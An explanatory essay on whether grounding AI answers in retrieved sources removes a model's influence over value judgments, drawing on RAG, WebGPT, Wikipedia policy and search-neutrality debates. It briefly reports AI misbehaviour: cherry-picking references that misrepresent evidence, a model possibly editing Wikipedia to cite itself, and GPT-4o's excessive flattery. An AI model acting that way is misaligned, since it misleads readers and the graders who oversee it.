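# Does grounding answers in retrieved sources reduce a language model's influence over values?

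## How AI answers are grounded in sources, and what influence over values means

Grounding means making a language model answer from documents it receives with the question, usually with citations. A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and without documents it has only that training to draw on. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google Search all give grounded answers now. Many people expect grounding to keep a model's own opinions out of what they read, since the content comes from somewhere else. Others think those opinions still shape the choice and handling of sources. Still others think that publishers, search companies and the businesses that deploy the models gain whatever influence the model loses.

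Suppose someone asks, "Should voting be compulsory?" Some evidence is relevant, such as how much turnout rises when a country fines people who don't vote. But somebody still has to weigh turnout against the freedom to abstain, and that can't be decided from turnout data alone. A grounded system returns a few paragraphs with links, and a person or a piece of software makes a choice at about eight points in producing them.

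The designers of these systems had more factual questions in mind. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), still the standard form of grounding, in which a search step finds documents and the model writes an answer from them. They objected that earlier models sometimes made things up, and that nobody could easily update what the models had memorised or see where an answer came from. So they joined a text generator to an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, and tested it on trivia and fact-checking. They also warned that no outside source, including Wikipedia, was likely to be free of bias. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave a model a text-only browser and the Bing search engine, and trained it to collect quotations as references so that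 human raters could check its facts. GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), gave word-for-word quotations from the documents along with its answers.

### From the question to the answer

The first choice is whether to search. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Web search*, says the model decides this based on the content of the prompt. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that Claude, Anthropic's model, searches for things that are recent or may have changed, and answers directly from "stable knowledge" such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. Under that rule, a model could reasonably search or not search when asked about compulsory voting, because the arguments are old but the laws occasionally change. If it doesn't search, its answer isn't grounded in retrieved sources, and the user gets the model's prior, meaning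 what it would say from training alone.

Others can also influence this first step. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on someone else's model, can write standing instructions that make Claude more or less likely to search. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that users can start a search manually. If their employer or university has disabled the feature, however, ChatGPT will not search even on request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. On Google Search, Google mostly makes the decision. Users cannot turn off AI Overviews, the generated summaries on the results page, although Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* points them to a filter that shows only links. WebGPT could also end its browsing without answering, and "controversial" was one of the available reasons for doing so.

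Claims about how grounding affects values apply only to grounded answers, and AI search systems do not always cite sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put about 56,000 queries to six AI search systems and found that 82% of answers from xAI's Grok and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. They could not tell whether the models had relied on memory or the systems had just not shown the links, and newer versions of both models have since been released. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 queries through Google and got an AI Overview for 57.8% of them, ranging from 84% for business questions to 32% for travel.

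Next, the model usually writes the search query. When ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after looking at the results. If the user has switched on memory, it may also draw on what it has stored about them. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for good vegan ones. Presumably a stored political affiliation could shape a query about voting in the same way. In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries at once. In Google's example for website owners, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches for the best herbicides and for removing weeds without chemicals, among others. These two searches reflect different attitudes to chemicals. For the voting question, a model that searched for "compulsory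 voting turnout effect" would find different documents from one that searched for "compulsory voting individual freedom", and a model that searched for both would find some of each.

The system then runs the query against a collection of documents, which has an owner. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, the retriever turns the query x and every document z into lists of numbers, q(x) and d(z), and gives each document a probability proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). The generator receives the few documents whose lists most closely match the query's. The formula does not account for which side a document takes. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note that later retrieval methods can also return documents that are all highly relevant but together favor one side.

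On the open web, the collection is a search company's index, and several parties decide what it contains. At its launch, ChatGPT search drew on third-party search providers and on material supplied directly by partner publishers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. Publishers have to allow OpenAI's crawler to appear there, and sites have to be included through a setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, to appear in Google's AI features. Operators can narrow the sources further. OpenAI lets them allow up to 100 web domains or block up to 100, and its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That seems sensible for a drug question, but an operator who answered questions about voting from a list of think tanks of one persuasion would determine much of the answer before the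 model read anything.

The search provider decides how sources are ranked. Google's AI features use the company's ordinary ranking systems, which set a higher bar for reliability on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information matters most. OpenAI says ChatGPT ranks sources using multiple factors meant to help users find relevant and reliable information. Reliability is easier to rank on a drug dosage than on compulsory voting, where an electoral commission, a political philosopher and a civil-liberties group may all be accurate but support different conclusions. Users have a small say in which links stand out. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that links from outlets a user has already picked will be easy to spot in AI answers. Position on the list matters because the model reads only a small part of it. In the test system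 of Yang and colleagues, the retriever returned 50 documents per question, and the model read five.

After ranking, the model makes most of the remaining choices. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page from the results and search within it. Recent Claude models can write and run code that filters the results so that only "relevant" material reaches the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. If the question is whether voting should be compulsory, a page from an electoral commission might hold a turnout figure in one paragraph and a note on conscientious objectors in another, and the model's choice of passage decides which of them can still affect the answer. WebGPT composed its answer from only the question and the quotations it had saved, so it could not go back to the rest of the pages at that stage. Operators can set how much search text the model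 gets, but the model selects the passages.

The model then writes its answer, and the retrieved documents only partly constrain it. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved document contained the answer, their system still got 11.8% of answers right on one set of questions, by drawing on what the model had learned in training. The model was small by present standards and the questions were factual, so the figure does not carry over to current models or to questions about values. But if a model can use its training to supply a fact that the sources lack, it can presumably supply a value judgment that they lack too.

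Citations come last. Google tells developers that each Gemini citation links a specific part of the answer to a web address. OpenAI's inline citations show readers only the most relevant references, while a separate, often longer list contains every address the model consulted. Zhang and colleagues found that AI search answers cited an average of 4.3 pages, compared with 10.3 links on an ordinary results page. A cited page may not support the sentence next to it, and the model may not have relied on that page at all.

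By this count, the model makes or shares six of the eight choices. Retrieval and ranking are mostly other people's work, and they limit everything that comes after them. The count doesn't measure how much each choice matters, and one operator's list of allowed domains could matter more than all six of the model's choices.

### Facts, reports and value judgments

The finished answer on compulsory voting will mix several kinds of sentences (these examples are invented). "Turnout is higher in countries that fine people for not voting" is a factual claim, and evidence can show whether it is true. "Many opponents regard staying at home as a political right" is also a factual claim, but it is about what other people value, and a system can state it without agreeing with them. "The gain in turnout is worth the small loss of freedom" is a value judgment, which is a claim about what is good, right,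 important or worth more weight, and facts alone do not settle it.

A very small edit can turn a report into a value judgment. If an answer says that an advocacy group considers the gain worth the loss, the system has reported a view. If the attribution is dropped, the system is asserting that view itself, perhaps with a footnote that makes it look like a finding. Some sentences are harder to classify. "The strongest argument for compulsory voting is equality" sounds like a summary of a debate, but somebody had to rank the arguments. Similarly, the word "small" in "small loss of freedom" is a judgment about how much the loss matters.

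An answer can also favor one side without containing any value judgment. If it gives four paragraphs to accurate turnout research and one accurate line to liberty, most readers will come away with an impression of which side has the better case. This is usually called informational bias, meaning slant produced by which true facts a text includes, leaves out or stresses. Yang and colleagues based their experiment on it. To a collection of documents, they added some that made verifiable claims but argued only one side of a controversy. They point out that checking the claims one at a time would not reveal the problem.

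Influence over values therefore has to include more than openly stated opinions. A model has this influence to the extent that using it instead of another model changes which positions the answers favor on contested questions. It could do this, for example, by stating an opinion, searching for one kind of document, or giving one side more space. Whether readers then change their minds is a separate question, since a model could greatly influence answers but have very little effect on people.

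### Measuring the influence

To measure where answers come down, researchers need a number. The stance score is the average position of a set of answers on contested questions, from -1 (all against) to +1 (all for). In the version that Yang and colleagues use, a second model reads each answer and labels it pro, neutral or con, which count as +1, 0 and -1. If P, N and C are the numbers of answers under each label, the score is

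s = (P - C) / (P + N + C).

Fifty answers in favour, thirty neutral and twenty against would give a score of +0.3. Yang and colleagues leave out refusals, answers that a content filter blocked, and cases where the second model's label was unreadable. Counting them as neutral would make a model that often refuses look balanced.

A score of zero can mean that every answer was neutral, or that half were firmly for and half firmly against. The score also doesn't measure whether answers lean left or right, because "for" only means yes to the question as worded. A model with consistent left-wing views could score near zero if "no" were the left-wing answer to half the questions.

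A bigger difficulty is that researchers cannot tell from a score where the stance came from. If a model already favours compulsory voting and the documents do too, the answer will favour it, and the two causes cannot be separated from the score alone, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can separate them by changing one at a time. The model effect is how much the answer changes when they swap the model and keep the documents the same. The source effect is how much it changes when they swap the documents and keep the model.

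Both kinds of swap are feasible. Yang and colleagues ran four models from four companies on the same questions and the same retrieved documents, so any difference in score had to come from the model. The score cannot separate a model's opinions from how it reads and follows instructions. To test the effect of sources, Lewis and colleagues, in the original RAG work, asked one model who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. They ran it once with Wikipedia from December 2016 and once with the December 2018 version. The model named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the newer index and 4% with the older one. On plain factual questions, then, the answer can depend almost entirely on the sources. Value questions may be different, since a model may have picked up fairly settled leanings on voting, while nothing in particular should make it keep naming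 an outdated president.

This example uses made-up scores to show how the two effects relate. Models A and B answer the same contested questions, first from training alone and then with one of two sets of documents.

| What the models read | Model A | Model B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | +0.4 | -0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both read set 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both read set 2 | -0.2 | -0.4 | 0.2 |
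| A reads set 1, B reads set 2 | +0.5 | -0.4 | 0.9 |

Without documents, the choice of model moves the score by 0.6. When both models read the same documents, the gap between them falls to 0.2 with either set. This gap is the model effect. Swapping set 1 for set 2 moves either model's score by 0.7, which is the source effect. For a system where somebody else supplies the documents, it would be correct to conclude from the two middle rows alone that grounding had removed two thirds of the model's influence.

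In the last row each model has found its own documents. A's searches have led it to set 1 and B's to set 2, and the gap is now 0.9, half as large again as it was with no documents at all. The arithmetic is simple: 0.9 is the model effect of 0.2 plus the source effect of 0.7. Grounding has made each model more obedient to its reading, and this increases the model's influence if the model also chooses the reading. (The opposite pairing is possible too. If A had found set 2 and B set 1, A would score -0.2 and B +0.3, and the two models would have changed places.)

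So the 0.7 measures the influence of whoever decided which set the model would read. If an operator's list of domains or a search company's ranking gave every model set 1, the influence is the operator's or the search company's. If the models' own queries and picks sent them to different sets, the 0.7 counts towards the models' influence. The scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. They are also hard to separate in real systems, because the model and search engine usually come as a package. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) gave three companies' models the same requests for news and got noticeably different mixes of outlets, but each model used its own maker's search function. A cleaner test would give several models the same list of search results and record which ones each model uses.

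## The case that grounding takes value judgments out of the model

The most hopeful view of grounding is that the system reports other people's value judgments and adds none of its own. An answer on compulsory voting would still contain judgments, but they would come from a party, court or philosopher the reader can name. The builders of early systems that cited sources argued for only parts of this view, and Wikipedia's rules for editors come close to it.

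The argument rests on who made the judgment. Suppose an answer reports, with a link, that a civil-liberties group regards abstaining as a right. The group made that judgment before anyone asked the question, and would have made it even if language models did not exist. An ungrounded opinion comes from the model's training, and nobody can trace it to a person who held it.

This argument covers only sentences that report what a source says. If a model writes "On balance, the case for compulsion is stronger" and none of its sources drew that conclusion, the judgment is the model's own. The argument also assumes that the model didn't write the source. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. Their model, WebGPT, couldn't do this because it could only search and follow links.

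When an answer attributes a value judgment to a source, people can check the attribution and argue with the source. If the answer cites a group, a reader can open the group's page, see whether it holds that view, and object that it has few members and a single donor. Not every reader has to do this, because one journalist or political opponent who catches a misquotation can publish it. An ungrounded opinion gives readers no source to check. The argument is much weaker if almost nobody follows the links.

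Documents are also easier to change than models. The original RAG system started naming new world leaders as soon as Lewis and colleagues gave it a newer copy of Wikipedia. Usually only a model's maker can retrain it, and retraining to correct one leaning may disturb others. If value judgments change with the documents as readily as leaders' names did, whoever maintains the documents can quickly correct a bad judgment by editing them.

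The last premise is that an accountable body can choose the documents, and this is where the argument is at its best.

### A hospital that supplies its own guidelines

A hospital might have a published policy for when intensive care beds run out. The patient with the better chance of survival goes first. If the chances are equal, the patient who has waited longer goes first, and age doesn't count. The hospital's assistant can read only the hospital's guidelines. A doctor asks it whether a 45-year-old should get the last bed ahead of a 78-year-old who has the same chance of survival and arrived earlier. The assistant answers that the older patient goes first, and cites the clause.

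That is a value judgment, and many people would reject it, for instance because the younger patient stands to lose more years of life. But the hospital's ethics committee made it publicly and under its own name, so a family that objects knows whom to write to. The assistant's answer should change if the committee edits the clause, but not if the hospital switches to another company's model. The model effect would therefore be close to zero and the source effect large.

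OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a site that collects the company's announcements, lists healthcare configurations from November 2026 in which models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. Such an index narrows what the model reads. But a doctor can't determine from medical evidence alone whether age should count, so the hospital would still have to add its own policy.

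The case weakens as the policy gets vaguer. If the clause refers to a "reasonable" chance of survival, or a second clause gives priority to hospital staff, somebody has to interpret the policy, and overnight that may be the assistant. The hospital could tell the system to quote clauses word for word and send everything else to a person on call. This would keep the model's judgment out, mostly by giving the model less to do. In the extreme case, it would only search the policy manual. So the argument is convincing mainly for questions that the institution has already answered.

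No equivalent of a hospital committee vouches for documents on the open web. To defend grounding on a question like compulsory voting, its supporters need a fair procedure for handling everyone's documents, and Wikipedia has the best-known one.

### Wikipedia's rules for reporting opinions

Wikipedia's volunteers have spent more than twenty years writing about controversies under rules that forbid them to take sides. The verifiability policy requires articles to be based on what reliable sources have already published, whatever the editors believe. An editor who adds a disputed statement must cite a source that directly supports it, and other editors may delete the statement if the citation is missing.

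A second rule, neutral point of view, covers the wording. An editor may not write that genocide is evil, but may write that a named person called it evil. When sources disagree, editors state in the text who holds each view. They also must not put "according to" in front of an uncontested fact, because that makes it look like one side's opinion.

Editors then have to decide how much space each view gets. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the English edition's instruction to explain the major points of view, "giving due weight for their prominence". Prominence here means prominence in reliable sources, not popularity with the public. In an invented example, most political scientists who write about compulsory voting support it and most voters oppose it. An editor who went by the scholarly literature would give the supporters more room. Someone who thinks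 voters are the best judges of their own freedom could fairly object.

Much therefore depends on which sources editors judge to be reliable. The verifiability policy generally prefers academic and peer-reviewed work, accepts textbooks and reputable newspapers, and warns against outlets whose views other sources widely consider promotional or extremist. The last test is somewhat circular, because editors need to know which sources to trust before they can use them to rule others out. A reliable source may still be partisan. Editors can also agree to leave a verifiable fact out of an article, even if it has a good citation.

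Wikipedians have not settled these questions. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), the foundation that runs the site set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise the neutrality policies of its 342 language editions. Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2026), reported that editors were still commenting on a proposed global standard in June 2026.

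Wikipedia's editors exercise their judgment in public. The site records every edit, and editors argue about sources on pages anyone can read. Research has generally found that articles with many editors of opposing politics are at least as neutral as comparable reference works, while articles with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect those editors' bias. A model that picks five sources and writes an answer in a few seconds is more like an editor working alone. Wikipedia also forbids editors to combine several sources to advance a conclusion that none of them reached, which AI search often does.

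Giving a model Wikipedia's rules doesn't make it a good Wikipedia editor either. Bri (2026), also writing in the volunteers' newspaper, reviewed *Seeing Like an AI*, a study that asked language models to detect and correct biased edits under the neutrality policy. The models detected bias with 64% accuracy, where guessing would have scored 50%. Yet participants judged the AI's edits more neutral and more fluent than human editors'. Newer models may be better at detecting bias. Still, these results suggest that readers can find prose neutral even when the model that wrote it is bad at detecting bias, which is a problem for anyone who relies on readers to catch slanted answers.

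### What the builders of citing systems hoped for

Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT collect references for the contractors who graded its answers, because it is hard to judge whether a claim is true, particularly if the claim is vague or subjective. Judging how well a set of sources supports the claim is easier, and graders agree more often about that. So the contractors did no research of their own, and counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The team also valued the method's transparency, since anyone could inspect the whole browsing session and users could follow up the sources.

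*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* made a similar case for exact quotations, which save people from reading an entire page to check one claim. Raters for its system, GopherCite, accepted the evidence only if it convinced them that the whole answer was true. They judged 80% of answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

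Value judgments don't fit this kind of test, because a quotation can show at most that somebody holds them.

Both teams acknowledged limits. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method rewarded models for cherry-picking, meaning choosing references that graders would find convincing even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Graders compared answers using the references the model had chosen. If nine studies found that fines raise turnout a lot and one found that they barely matter, a model could quote only the one, and a grader who did no outside research might never learn about the nine. The team expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested debate as one remedy, which trains models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

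They also had to decide which sources deserved trust, and did not expect everyone to agree. Fifty-six contractors produced the training data, with about half coming from the busiest five. When two contractors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. Training therefore gave the model a fairly small group's idea of a good answer, whatever the web pages contained.

A small test showed that web access had not removed WebGPT's cultural assumptions. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 of its answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty used the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. When asked specifically about Vietnamese weddings, WebGPT usually described them, so it could find the material. The researchers listed the training text, the search data, the contractors and themselves as possible influences, but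 could not say how much each had contributed.

GopherCite's design raises a different problem. The probability of an answer and its evidence splits into two parts:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents).

GopherCite writes its answer first and then a quotation to support it. Both steps depend on the documents, so the answer may well have come from them. But GopherCite's builders did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer. They did not screen out untrustworthy sources, and they found that the model could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative collections.

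### Company policies on contested topics

AI companies mostly promise that their models will be objective, not that they will leave all judgment to the sources. OpenAI publishes a rulebook for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company aims for its models to be objective by default and avoid steering users with an agenda, while remaining willing to explore any perspective. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses people's autonomy and intellectual freedom, and OpenAI's wish not to adjudicate morality. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Nakano and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

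However, objectivity is only a default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules. OpenAI ranks developers above users in authority, so a business that builds on the model can presumably ask it to argue for one side, within limits such as a ban on helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

If grounding alone removed the model's judgment, OpenAI would hardly need an objectivity rule for answers that come with sources. Having the rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between developers' specifications and what models do, citing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, against OpenAI's specification.

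Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* says that users who ask about registration, polling places, dates or ballots will see a banner. For the 2026 US midterms, the banner points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service from Democracy Works. As in the hospital case, a company has openly chosen a source, and critics can object to the choice. But these questions are about where and how to vote. TurboVote does not cover whether voting should be compulsory, and Google's higher bar for reliability does not settle that question either.

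### What would have to be true

For grounding to take value judgments out of the model on a question like compulsory voting, different models must reach roughly the same position when they read the same documents. When they do their own searches, their leanings must not determine what they find or use. The answer must present each side's arguments in roughly the proportions found in the sources, or in proportions that someone has openly chosen. The citations must lead to the documents the answer is actually based on, and enough people must open them for mistakes to be noticed.

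Someone accountable would also have to choose the documents, or at least the rules for choosing them. A hospital with a clear policy can do this, and it can test whether the other conditions hold for the questions its staff ask. A general assistant on the open web would have to meet these conditions on every controversy its users raise, using a ranking that a search company designed and no public body approved.

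## The case that grounding only hides the model's value judgments

On a less hopeful view, grounding leaves the model's value judgments in place and makes them harder to see. When a model states that voting should be compulsory, readers can recognise the opinion and dispute it. But if the model picks four sources, three by supporters, and summarises them with links, readers may form the same opinion and mistake it for a finding. Critics made a similar complaint about search engines long before search engines wrote answers.

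### The dispute over neutral search

Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000) that search engines raise political as well as technical questions. They said that search engines systematically left out some sites and types of site and gave prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A ranking could therefore have political effects even if none of its builders had a political aim. As Phillips-Brown recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), they showed that the technical design of search engines at the time unfairly favoured the sites of the wealthy and powerful, and that other designs would not have done so. This is a narrower claim than that every ranking is biased, because engineers could have avoided the slant.

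The legal dispute began with Foundem, a British price-comparison service that Adam and Shivaun Raff founded in 2005. In June 2006 a change to Google's algorithm dropped it from the top three results to positions in the seventies, although it stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs started a movement for "search neutrality", demanding that search engines rank pages on relevance alone. Their case against Google ended with the EU fining the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

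The law professor James Grimmelmann argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* that search is "inherently subjective", because a search engine always has to guess what different users want. Yahoo and Google had different opinions of Foundem, and he asked who was to say that Yahoo was right (quoted in Goldman, *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, 2011). He found eight meanings of neutrality and thought that none of them worked. His own summary of the essay, The Laboratorium's *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), gives some of his reasons. Search engines can't treat all sites equally, since people use them to tell sites apart. A rule that they must return only "good" results would dictate what users may see, and a rule that they must maximise relevance would be too vague for regulators to enforce. He was writing about what the law should require, and still thought that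 antitrust, copyright and hidden advertising raised legitimate complaints.

Phillips-Brown, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that no search engine could meet the relevance-based definition of neutrality, which requires that no value except relevance affect its ranking. A page can be relevant in several ways. It can be about the topic, cover something salient (roughly, well known or much discussed), cover something similar to the topic, or contain a lot of information. Suppose one page reports a detailed study of turnout in a small Swiss canton, and another briefly describes the well-known case of Australia. The Swiss page is more informative, while the Australian page is more salient. Neither is more relevant overall until someone decides how much each quality counts, and because the idea of relevance doesn't settle that, the decision has to depend on some other value.

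Values other than relevance can affect a search engine's ranking in two ways. They *supplement* relevance when they determine the order of pages that relevance alone cannot rank, which Phillips-Brown thinks is unavoidable. They *override* relevance when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the EU said Google had done, and a search engine can avoid that. Neither is good or bad in itself. For example, a search engine that blocks child abuse material overrides relevance, and presumably should. Phillips-Brown adds that the argument also applies to AI search engines that answer questions directly.

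### The argument applied to AI answers

For grounded answers, the case that the model's judgments remain but are hidden runs roughly like this:

1. More relevant material exists than an answer can hold.
2. Any rule for choosing among this material favours something.
3. Sources that disagree about values do not say how to weigh those values.
4. The system therefore has to weigh them, and its citations make the weighing look like reporting.

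There is clearly more material on compulsory voting than one answer can use. Political scientists have studied turnout in Australia, Belgium and elsewhere, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether citizens have a duty to vote. The AI search answers that Zhang and colleagues tested cited about four pages each. A longer answer could include more, but few people who ask the question want to read forty pages. When a single document settles the question, as with the hospital's rule on intensive care beds, the premise is false and the argument does not apply.

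Even a rule that picks sources at random favours something, because it is fair only between the things that someone has decided to draw from, such as pages or sides. Suppose a search returns 40 equally good pages, of which 30 support compulsory voting and 10 oppose it, and the answer has room for four. If the system draws four pages at random, it will use three supporting pages and one opposing page on average, and about 30% of answers will use no opposing page at all. If it draws two pages from each side, both sides always appear, but each opposing page is three times as likely to be used as each supporting page. Phillips-Brown makes the same point with a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two of them Democrats and four Republicans. The newspaper can give every candidate an equal chance or both parties an equal chance, but it can't do both.

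Another possible exception is a rule that passes on what people already favour. *Does Google shape what we know?* replies to Introna and Nissenbaum that search engines only channel attention, and that users determine the outcome. If so, a system could give the most space to the most linked-to arguments about voting without adding anything of its own. But Grimmelmann had already written, in a passage that appears in The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*, that a search engine adding no values would "merely replicate the underlying biases of the web itself", which he thought were heavily commercial.

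Phillips-Brown describes a small political party that is struggling to become known. The operators of a search engine have nothing against it, but they give a lot of weight to salience, so its pages rank low and it stays obscure. The party can fairly complain, since the operators could have given salience less weight. Similarly, a religious objection to compulsory voting that few people hold would rarely appear in an answer based on links. OpenAI's rule against steering users with an agenda would not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone having an agenda.

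This premise holds, but it proves less than critics may want. A rule that favours something isn't necessarily biased in any way worth objecting to. If all choices count as bias, the word no longer distinguishes a careful answer from a rigged one. Phillips-Brown avoids this problem by separating two complaints. It is pointless to complain that some outside value affects the results, because one always will, but reasonable to complain about which value does, especially if it overrides relevance. If an answer about compulsory voting leaves out the most relevant study of turnout because the study's findings help the wrong side, the answer's makers can't defend the omission by pointing out that every answer leaves something out. In the legal debate, Manne and Wright also complained that supporters of search neutrality had largely failed to address whether search engine bias does enough harm to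 justify regulation.

The premise about disagreement over values is the strongest of the four. An electoral commission's page might show that fines for not voting raise turnout by ten percentage points, and a civil-liberties group's page might argue that abstaining is a right. Neither page settles how large an increase in turnout would justify limiting that right. The system could look for a source that weighs turnout against the right, such as a report by a parliamentary committee that heard both sides and recommended compulsory voting. But a committee in another country may have heard much the same evidence and recommended against it, and then the system has to choose between the two committees.

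Phillips-Brown accepts that a searcher's purpose can supply the weights and so fully determine what is relevant. For example, a student who has to oppose compulsory voting in a debate wants the arguments against it, so an answer made up mostly of those isn't slanted. But many people who ask whether voting should be compulsory are just exploring the subject, and Phillips-Brown argues that this purpose leaves the weights open.

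### Whether the model has to do the weighing

Even if the sources don't settle how much weight each view should get, the system may not have to rely on the model's judgment. Some rules for choosing are easier to defend than others, and someone can publish a rule before anybody asks the question. Wikipedia's editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, and a public broadcaster might give each side of a referendum equal time. If a grounded system followed a published rule of this kind, critics could challenge the rule, and less would depend on the model's judgment.

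Grimmelmann suggests another possible rule in *What to Do About Google?*, a later column in Communications of the ACM that compares three ways of thinking about a search engine. If it is a conduit, like a telephone network, it should treat all websites fairly. If it is an editor, its choices are a matter of judgment, and putting its own pages first is no worse than a newspaper promoting its own sports coverage. If it is an advisor, like a hotel concierge, it should be loyal to the person asking. Grimmelmann prefers the advisor view, under which the real offence is deception, when a search company presents results as its best effort while knowing it could do better.

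An advisor's loyalty to the user works well for restaurants but less well for compulsory voting, because someone who already opposes it may want only more reasons to oppose it. Grimmelmann accepts this consequence, writing that if people want Google to steer users towards views that differ from the users' own, their goal isn't neutrality. ChatGPT can already use stored information about a user when it writes a search query, so a loyal system with this ability could give two neighbours opposite answers and serve both well by its own standard. An equal-time rule would give them the same answer, but it would also give a fringe position as much room as a widely held one.

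A model that must give each side equal space still has to decide how many sides there are. For example, it must decide whether the argument from religious conscience is a separate side or part of the argument from liberty. The rule narrows the model's discretion but doesn't remove it, and experiments are needed to measure how much remains.

The four premises show at most that the system as a whole has to weigh values, and that system includes a search company's ranking and an operator's list of domains as well as a model. If the ranking returns nine supporting pages and one opposing page, and the model faithfully summarises all ten in proportion, the balance between the two sides comes from the ranking. To show that the model also affects how values are weighed, critics need evidence that swapping the model changes the result. Part of that evidence would come from testing [whether models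 favour some publishers over others when the content is the same].

### What a written answer adds to a list of links

A list of links already reflects choices, but a written answer involves more. Potthast (2023) traced the history of search in a talk, from card catalogues through ranked results to direct answers and language models, and cited a 2020 paper, written with Hagen and Stein, that named "the dilemma of the direct answer". Search engines first compiled sources that matched a query, and later recommended a single source and extracted an answer from it. Users seem to prefer this, but it has greater drawbacks than they might expect, both for them and for the developers. With a question like compulsory voting, one drawback is presumably that a reader who gets an answer at once doesn't see how differently other people weigh the same considerations.

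In *Situating Search*, a response to Google's 2021 plans for conversational search based on language models, Shah and Bender (2022) examined what users lose when an answer replaces a list of results. In one example, someone at risk of eviction asks who can help. The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. On a results page, the person can see a range of these and start to work out what kinds of help exist. If a model merges them into one paragraph with a link or two, the person no longer sees that range. Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it was "infantilizing" to think that people get information by having an expert hand it to them.

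Shah and Bender also argued that an answer sounds more final than a list of places to look, and that answering a question tends to endorse its assumptions. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Similarly, a model that answers "Why is compulsory voting undemocratic?" as asked takes the side that it is undemocratic, while a list of links could include a page that rejects the premise.

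Some of this criticism is out of date. Shah and Bender complained that nothing in the proposed designs reliably tied the generated text to the page it cited, whereas current systems usually retrieve documents before generating an answer. They also doubted that language models could reason at all. But their point about range doesn't depend on models making mistakes, because even a perfectly accurate summary replaces several authors with one.

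The model has to write sentences, which relate claims to each other in a way that lists don't. The invented sentences "Although compulsory voting limits freedom, it raises turnout" and "Although compulsory voting raises turnout, it limits freedom" make the same two claims and could carry the same two citations. Most readers would still say that the first leans towards compulsion and the second against it. That lean comes entirely from the word order, not from either source. This is the best support for the claim that citations make weighing look like reporting, since a reader who checked both links would find nothing wrong.

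Shah and Bender thought it was not enough to present several viewpoints and label the question as disputed, because readers also need to know how widely people support each view and what kind of sources back it. For example, an answer might say that some experts favour compulsory voting and others oppose it, with a link for each. It would read the same whether the experts split evenly or nine to one.

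However, a list of search results is hardly better for someone who opens only the top result and reads one group's case. A written answer can give that person both arguments in a hundred words and show which groups hold which view. Whether an answer hides more than a list does therefore depends partly on how many links people would otherwise have opened.

### Measuring and publishing the hidden judgments

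Another reply accepts that the system weighs values but holds that researchers can bring these hidden judgments into the open. Introna and Nissenbaum wanted search engines to disclose their ranking rules. Grimmelmann answered that site owners would use a public algorithm to push spam up the rankings, and Cutts, who worked at Google, recommended Grimmelmann's essay in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. Granka (2010) revisited Introna and Nissenbaum's article, assessed which early concerns about search engines were still relevant, and argued that technical changes made a new approach to measuring diversity and democracy online necessary.

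Publishing the rules would help less with language models anyway, because the way a model weighs liberty against turnout isn't written down anywhere. Outsiders can instead give several models the same 40 pages on compulsory voting, measure how much space each model gives to each argument, and publish the figures. Spammers would learn much less from these figures than from a ranking formula.

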